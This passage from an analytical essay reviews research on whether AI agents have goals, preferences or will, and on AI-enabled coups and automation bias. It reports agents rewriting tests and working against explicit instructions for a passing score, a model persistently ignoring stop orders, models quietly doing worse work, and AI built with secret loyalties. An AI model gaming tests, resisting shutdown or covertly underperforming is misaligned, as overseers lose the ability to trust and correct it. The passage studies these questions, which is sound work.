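An observer can also predict a coding agent's behaviour from its goals. If the agent's goal is only to pass a test, and it expects nobody to read its changes, it will rewrite the test. If its goal is working software, it will repair the program. The observer can tell these goals apart by locking the test file, because an agent that aims only to pass will look for another shortcut, while one that aims for working software will carry on as before. This method fails when the observer assumes the wrong goal, and past behaviour often fits several. It also fails if the agent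 has no steady goal and its behaviour varies from day to day for no reason anyone can find.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is erratic in this way. They divided error into bias, which recurs whenever a model repeats a task, and variance, which changes from run to run. If an agent rewrites the test in every one of 100 runs, we can explain this well by attributing a goal to it, but we can't predict mistakes that differ every time that way. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more erratic in some experiments and less erratic in others.

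This is mildly reassuring about takeover, which would take many steps. But variance can make up a larger share of a model's error without the model making more mistakes. Suppose one model's error consists of 9 units of bias and 1 of variance, and a better model's consists of 1 of each. The share from variance rises from 10 to 50 per cent, while the total error falls from 10 units to 2.

### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

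MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming a goal than by assuming chance:

MEG = max over β of E [ Σ ( ln P(choice | goal, β) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here *n* is the number of options, E is the average over what the system actually does, and Σ sums over its decisions. *P* is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker assigns to the system's choice. For a single decision, *P* is proportional to e^(β × U), where *U* is how much the option is expected to serve the goal and β measures how reliably the goal-seeker picks the better option. The goal-seeker chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best option when β is large. The observer uses whichever β best predicts the system's choices,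 so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal. "Maximum entropy" means that the model includes no assumptions about the system beyond the goal and how well the system achieves it.

In the researchers' example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse scores +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

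1. The best β makes the model's probability of going towards the cheese equal to 0.8. Since e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, β is about 0.69.
2. The average logarithm of the model's probabilities is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
3. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because the goal predicts its behaviour equally well with a negative β. A mouse that always turns left scores 0, because it reaches the cheese only half the time.

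However, the mouse that always turns left would score 0.69 if the observer took "being on the left" as its goal. Any system that behaves consistently looks fully goal-directed if its own actions are treated as the goal, so the observer has to choose a goal that the behaviour could have failed to fit. For the same reason, scoring a language model on how well it pursues the text it writes would reveal little. An observer can also miss a goal by measuring the wrong things, so a low score is only weak evidence that a system has no goals.

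MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured. During training, the game-playing agent that later ran past the coin would have scored highly for pursuing it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore changes the agent's surroundings and examines the network's internal representations.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week only through its effects on tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow as towards its state next week. Observers should therefore be able to detect evidence of a distant goal early, if they measure the right part of the world.

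### Whether language models do their best

MEG can be low because a system is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate ability from effort, so they measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers separately tested skills such as measuring to estimate how tall a tower the model could build if it used its full ability. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm, the estimate is 17.5 cm, and the model builds a tower of 17 cm. The model gained 2 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.5 cm,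 so its score is 0.8.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, even on tasks with five blocks or fewer. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter hurt its performance.

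The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and ranking them by how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down gave mostly the same order. Goal-directedness may therefore be a fairly stable trait. But the models tested are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length because those models kept making up the results of their own actions. The study also measured only how strongly models pursue a goal that someone gives them. A model that neglects its assigned task might be weakly goal-directed, or it might be following a habit from training, such as keeping answers short.

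### Whether models have preferences of their own

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for goals that nobody had assigned. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then tried to give each outcome a single number, its utility, that would predict the choices.

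Utility scores can represent preferences only if the preferences don't form a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. If a model chose between each pair of outcomes at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

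GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also rated changes to their values as less desirable, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models actively resist them.

The most common objection is that the method creates the preferences it finds. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the study's main findings didn't hold up when indifference was an available answer. In their survey tests of five models, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' opinions by more than the typical difference between countries.

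Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. To take an invented example, if a model prefers letting newspapers criticise local officials to building a new stadium, and thinks letting them criticise the president too is better still, it should also prefer that to the stadium. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the last, and had models compare every statement with 30 unrelated ones. On average, across 16 model versions, the preference for the ladder statement over the unrelated one rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Yet when the models compared the statements in a ladder directly, they ordered them correctly about 97 per cent of the time.

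This standard is strict because one small dip counts as a failure, and most of the preferences rose overall. But the results are evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with size. GPT-5.4 passed less often than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom, topics on which the people who wrote their training text also disagree.

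For takeover, it matters more whether a preference affects what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred seven models' preferences well enough to predict 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Language-model judges preferred work done for an outcome the model liked over work done for one it disliked in only 51.2 per cent of decided comparisons, which is about chance. Work done under a plain instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent. The models wrote worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so they hadn't just ignored the promises.

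In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), models had to start work on whatever they chose. The researchers offered 20 models two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. The models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as converting Roman numerals, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences over questions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The same trend for professional tasks mostly disappeared once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a certain position.

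No company would train its models to dislike tedious work, so the models' dislike of it is some evidence against the argument that a machine's goals all come from its makers' intentions. But people often complain about tedious work, and the models may have picked up the attitude from text. Wang and colleagues couldn't check whether they had, because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

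Other studies find real patterns that don't generalise well. Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), distinguish being consistent about what is at stake from being unaffected by irrelevant details. They find that attitudes to risk vary nearly fourfold between model families. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was described in pleasurable terms, such as a treat, as when it was described in practical terms. People are swayed in similar ways. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from questions with choices in games, and finds that they differ most consistently on how much money the model itself ends up with.

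Today's models have tendencies that predict their answers to similar questions, but those tendencies are much weaker evidence of goals that would guide an agent through weeks of work. An agent's assigned task still seems to affect its behaviour far more than any preferences of its own.

### Four positions and their forecasts

The table lists the forecasts that follow most naturally from four positions. "No will" here means the view that machines are safe because they want nothing. Searle could agree that machines want nothing and still accept the forecasts in the last row, provided the behaviour isn't described as wanting. The word in brackets shows whether the evidence so far is for the forecast, against it, mixed, or too thin to judge (open).

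| Position | The task is new | Nobody gives a goal | A stop order conflicts with the task | Ability grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intuition | Results collapse where practice runs out (mixed) | No particular forecast | The agent misreads unclear orders, in no consistent direction (mixed) | People keep their lead on unfamiliar problems (against) |
| No will | The agent follows its instructions or fails aimlessly (against) | It does nothing consistent (mixed) | It stops once the order is clear (mixed) | No lasting aims appear (open) |
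| Will as function | It keeps its aim and changes its method (for) | It falls back on stable preferences (mixed) | The outcome depends on how it ranks the order and the task (for) | Its aims become steadier (mixed) |
| Will irrelevant | It finds effective methods that nobody intended (for) | It is harmless unless training has left it an objective (open) | It resists if finishing is worth more than resisting costs (mixed) | It resists more as resisting gets easier, unless designers change the objective (open) |

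The clearest result counts against "no will" on new tasks. If the agents in OpenAI's security test had only been malfunctioning, their errors should have had no common aim. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days towards a passing score, against explicit instructions. Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against "no intuition" on unfamiliar problems, though the rejected research papers show that some kinds of judgment still lag well behind.

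The stop-order results do not separate the positions cleanly. Gemini obeyed once the order was clear. Someone who thinks it has no will can say the researchers removed an ambiguity, and a functionalist can say they changed its priorities. Grok 4's persistent noncompliance is harder to explain as confusion.

Giving agents no goal at all could teach us more. Wang and colleagues gave models "free time". When asked to write whatever they liked, the models produced 400 essays, and another model labelled 84 per cent of them "contemplative". When given web access and a computer, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more before stopping.

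These sessions lasted at most ten turns, too short to show whether a model would stick with a project. A better test would last for weeks and use several differently worded invitations. If an agent kept returning to one project and found ways around obstacles to it, that would be strong evidence against the "no will" position. If its interests changed with the wording, a functionalist would have to admit that it had no aims of its own, even if it pursued other people's aims well.

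### If machines never refuse

If machines have no will, safety work should focus on the people who instruct them and on incomplete objectives. A company would test its scoring rules for loopholes, limit what agents can access, and record who instructed them. These precautions are sensible under every view in the table.

A machine with no will of its own would do whatever its owner wanted, whereas rulers have always depended on people who might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

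Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They describe three routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to themselves into its systems, which would remain when the army or the government adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers before anyone could respond.

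None of these would be an AI takeover in the sense used so far, since people would stay in charge, but the result might be just as hard for everyone else to reverse. People who are reassured by machines having no will therefore have more reason to worry about who commands them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law instead of any one person, that independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable ones. An AI system that follows the law would have to refuse some orders. It could do this and always let people stop it, because refusing to act differs from resisting control. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and still hand over his rifle when relieved of duty. Engineers could similarly aim for an agent that may decline a task but never interferes with anyone who wants to switch it off.

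Present models are unreliable at this. One agent, for example, dropped its objection to the Hugging Face attack. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, models wrote worse for harmful causes even after the researchers had removed open refusals. Quietly doing bad work might hinder a would-be dictator, but it's a poor safeguard because nobody can see when it is happening or whether the model has judged the cause correctly.

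### If people keep the grave decisions

Anyone who thinks machines can't replicate human discretion has a strong reason to keep people in charge of decisions such as launching weapons. This policy works only if those people use their discretion, and they often don't.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists graded 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

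People have less time to decide in war. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to trust the system. They fired, killing both airmen. The crew was formally in control, but it's hard to see what discretion they could have exercised in that minute with the information they had.

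In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. This partly supports the sceptic. If people have better judgment in grave decisions, adding them should help, but if machines overtake them, a human supervisor may make results worse. Even then, a supervisor might be worth keeping as someone to hold responsible and someone who could refuse an illegal order.

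Supervisors also get little of the practice that good intuition requires. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a person checks 100 cases a day, she will see an error about once every ten working days, and if she misses it, she may never find out. Petrov had advantages that many supervisors lack, including other evidence to consult and a reason to distrust new equipment.

Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. Screeners then see weapons more often, and find out at once if they have missed a fake one. The same method could train people who supervise AI agents, whose ordinary mistakes are frequent enough to imitate. It would be riskier in a nuclear command centre, where an officer used to fake alarms might assume that a real one was another drill.
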